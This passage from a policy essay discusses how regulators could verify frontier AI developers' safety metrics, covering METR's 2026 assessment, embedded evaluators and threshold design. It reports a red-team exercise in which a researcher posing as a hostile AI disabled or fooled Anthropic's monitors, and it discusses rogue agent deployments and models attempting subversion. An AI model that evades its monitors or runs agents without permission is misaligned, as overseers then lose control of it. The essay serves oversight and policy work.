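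The experiment tested the changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Gujarat's board could close a factory, so owners had reason to fear an honest report, whereas the American state laws on AI mostly provide for fines. There are also far fewer AI evaluators than pollution auditors. With five developers and perhaps six qualified evaluators, a developer could often guess which one would come next. Central payment and repeated measurements would still work with so few evaluators. For example, a second team could recount a fifth of the figures that the first had approved.

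### METR's assessment of four companies

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carried out the broadest outside assessment so far of how developers use their own models. It studied Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. The companies also supplied private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a confidential report for each company and then a public one. The companies could remove their own private information from the public report but had no right to approve it.

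METR assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that internal agents plausibly had the ability, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. Part of the evidence came from a METR researcher's three-week attack on Anthropic's monitoring. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the researcher, standing in for a hostile AI system, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the attack almost at once if they had also read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's reasoning. A regulator that asked only for a detection rate would not learn how much detection depended on what the monitors could read.

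METR acknowledges that the pilot was not designed to hold companies to account. Any company could leave without public notice until it approved the use of its private information. If the next edition covers three companies, readers may not know whether the fourth declined to join or left after seeing what METR had found. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Those choices helped METR keep the companies' cooperation, but comparing companies is one of the main reasons for a regulator to collect numbers. If the law required companies to take part, they could not leave quietly, and the regulator would have much less need for tact.

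Outsiders with good access can still reach conclusions unwelcome to the developer. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR's evaluators, who had seen additional private material, wrote in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

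### Evaluators with a desk at the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. The argument for this is that testing the finished model comes too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such a test could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development.

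Anthropic's arrangement with METR began in October. OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms for METR below come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The terms for Apollo come from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

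| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and records of flagged behaviour |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, and selects the staff Apollo may speak to |
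| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly | OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

The other OpenAI assignments are narrower. METR will study the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. The fourth assessor, Goodfire, will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise. A researcher quoted in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* said that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and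 that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

Under these terms, if an employee told Apollo that OpenAI had counted skimmed changes as reviewed, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal. At Anthropic, METR presumably cannot reread customers' conversations to estimate how many violations a filter misses, because customer data are off limits. None of OpenAI's assessors is assigned to verify how much the company uses its models. Apollo comes closest, since it will test the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use.

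The arrangements also lack most of what made Gujarat's auditors honest. The companies choose their evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to be independent and rules out those who own shares in the company. But Anthropic will pay Accenture, another of its evaluators, directly, and the two already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with non-profits that would fund their own work.

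Another dispute was over control of publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites unnamed people who said both companies still wanted strict editorial control as late as 5 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication.

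Delaying publication is reasonable when a report describes a weakness in a monitor that someone could exploit, but the regulator needn't wait. A law could require evaluators to send the regulator their full findings immediately, and let them argue with the company afterwards about what the public may read.

### What should a number trigger?

Verified metrics also need to have consequences. Bodkin and colleagues object that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has tied limits to its automation metrics, so Anthropic's index could rise from 26 per cent to 60 without anyone being required to act.

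A small office can easily apply a fixed threshold, and a developer can plan for it. It is also harder to lobby against in an individual case, because it is set before anyone knows who will cross it. Choosing the level is difficult. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, many of whom doubted that anyone could define an effective limit for automated research. One said that the more concrete a red line is, the more "decoupled" it becomes from the danger.

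Firms also tailor what they do to the metric, as Gujarat's suspiciously tidy pollution readings showed. If regulators limited unattended runs to eight hours, a developer could have its agents stop after seven hours and 50 minutes for someone to click "continue", without adding any real supervision. A regulator that received the full distribution of run lengths would at least see that many runs stopped just short of eight hours.

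Managing to a metric can still be useful. England's hospitals had a target to deal with emergency patients within four hours, and many patients left the department just before the deadline. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye found that the target distorted some medical decisions, including admissions, but also cut affected patients' waits by 19 minutes and their mortality by 14 per cent. The target worked because waiting was harmful. A limit on a metric only loosely connected to harm, such as the share of text that agents write, would be more likely to distort decisions without reducing harm.

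A regulator could instead judge each case on its facts. In another Gujarat experiment, published in 2018, Duflo and the same colleagues doubled the rate of factory inspections but assigned the extra ones at random. Compliance improved only slightly. The board's own inspectors had been better than random assignment at finding the worst polluters, and the researchers estimated that inspections at the board's discretion would cut pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random. This is good evidence for letting officials decide where to inspect, but it does not show that they should also decide, case by case, what the rules require.

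Discretion can also be slow. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, about four months after the Hugging Face attack. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general described that attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A court can examine all 80 in detail, but only after they have happened. Khan adds that when a body is free to revise its own standards, the most technically capable party before it, usually a developer, can continuously influence it.

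A regulator could combine the two approaches by using a threshold only to demand an explanation. Under the ten-point limit on falls in expert review, for example, a developer might have 15 days to explain why the share of major changes that experts review fell from 48 to 35 per cent. If it had changed its definition of "major", examiners could sample the reclassified changes. If its reviewers had left, the regulator could ask it to slow its agents until it had hired more. Officials could not ignore the fall, but they could decide against further action if the developer had a good reason for it.

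Bodkin and colleagues propose stopping work on any piece of research that the responsible staff can't explain to an auditor, until they can. Repeated failures would suspend the unit's authority to release anything. The rule needs no company-wide number, and its penalties are narrow enough to use often, which makes them a more credible threat than shutting down the whole company. But the rule depends on auditors who can judge the answers, and a well-rehearsed team might pass without understanding much.

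### Cost, staff and unsettled definitions

Regulators have few staff to do this work. A team of 36 enforces the EU's AI Act, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. Khan points to the danger of understaffing in OpenAI's federal proposal, which would require the government to evaluate each frontier model before release but let the developer release it anyway if the evaluators missed their deadline. An agency with fewer staff would miss more deadlines, so developers could release more models without a completed evaluation.

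Periodic returns would require much less work, because Khan counts only about five frontier developers. A rough estimate for three metrics might look like this:

| Task | Yearly work |
|---|---|
| Comparing 20 returns with revenue and earlier quarters, at 80 hours each | 1,600 hours |
| Checking 300 records per return, at 20 minutes each | 2,000 hours |
| Pursuing 3 false alarms, at 480 hours each | 1,440 hours |
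| Total | 5,040 hours, or about three full-time staff |

If each of the 60 readings a year has a 5 per cent chance of crossing its threshold for an innocent reason, the regulator would get an average of three false alarms a year. The hours are guesses, but the true figures would have to be more than ten times higher for the work to need a team the size of the EU's. Finding the right three people may be harder than paying them, because developers want to hire the same specialists.

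Investigating a real incident takes far more work. Three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack and had so much material that they delegated much of the reading to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident", according to Mother Jones. Examiners could also use AI to read logs, but they should check a random sample of its judgments by hand, for the same reason they check the developer's.

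Reporting would also cost developers money. The Next Web argues that a large company could easily meet federal rules of the kind OpenAI wants, while a smaller one would have to build a department to comply. A revenue threshold like the $500 million in the state laws would exempt most small firms, but Khan still sees a "tollbooth" for a start-up that crosses into the frontier tier. Reporting a few totals from existing billing logs would cost little. A team of embedded evaluators would cost much more, so a regulator could reserve such teams for the largest developers and for companies whose earlier figures had proved unreliable.

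The objection about definitions is stronger. Khan notes that Congress ordered reports of critical cyber incidents in 2022, and the government still had no settled definition of a reportable one four years later. "Loss of control" and "recursive self-improvement" are at least as hard to define. But a regulator can count tokens or sample code reviews without defining either term, which is a good reason to start with a few plain measures. When it improves a definition, it could ask developers to report under both versions for two quarters so that analysts can connect the old series to the new one.

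The regulator could set no thresholds in the first year, since nobody can choose a sensible level before seeing a normal one. Developers would then have no immediate reason to tailor their figures to a threshold. But a developer that expected future limits to be based on first-year levels might still report as much automation as it plausibly could, to get looser limits later. Examiners should therefore sample the logs from the first report onwards.
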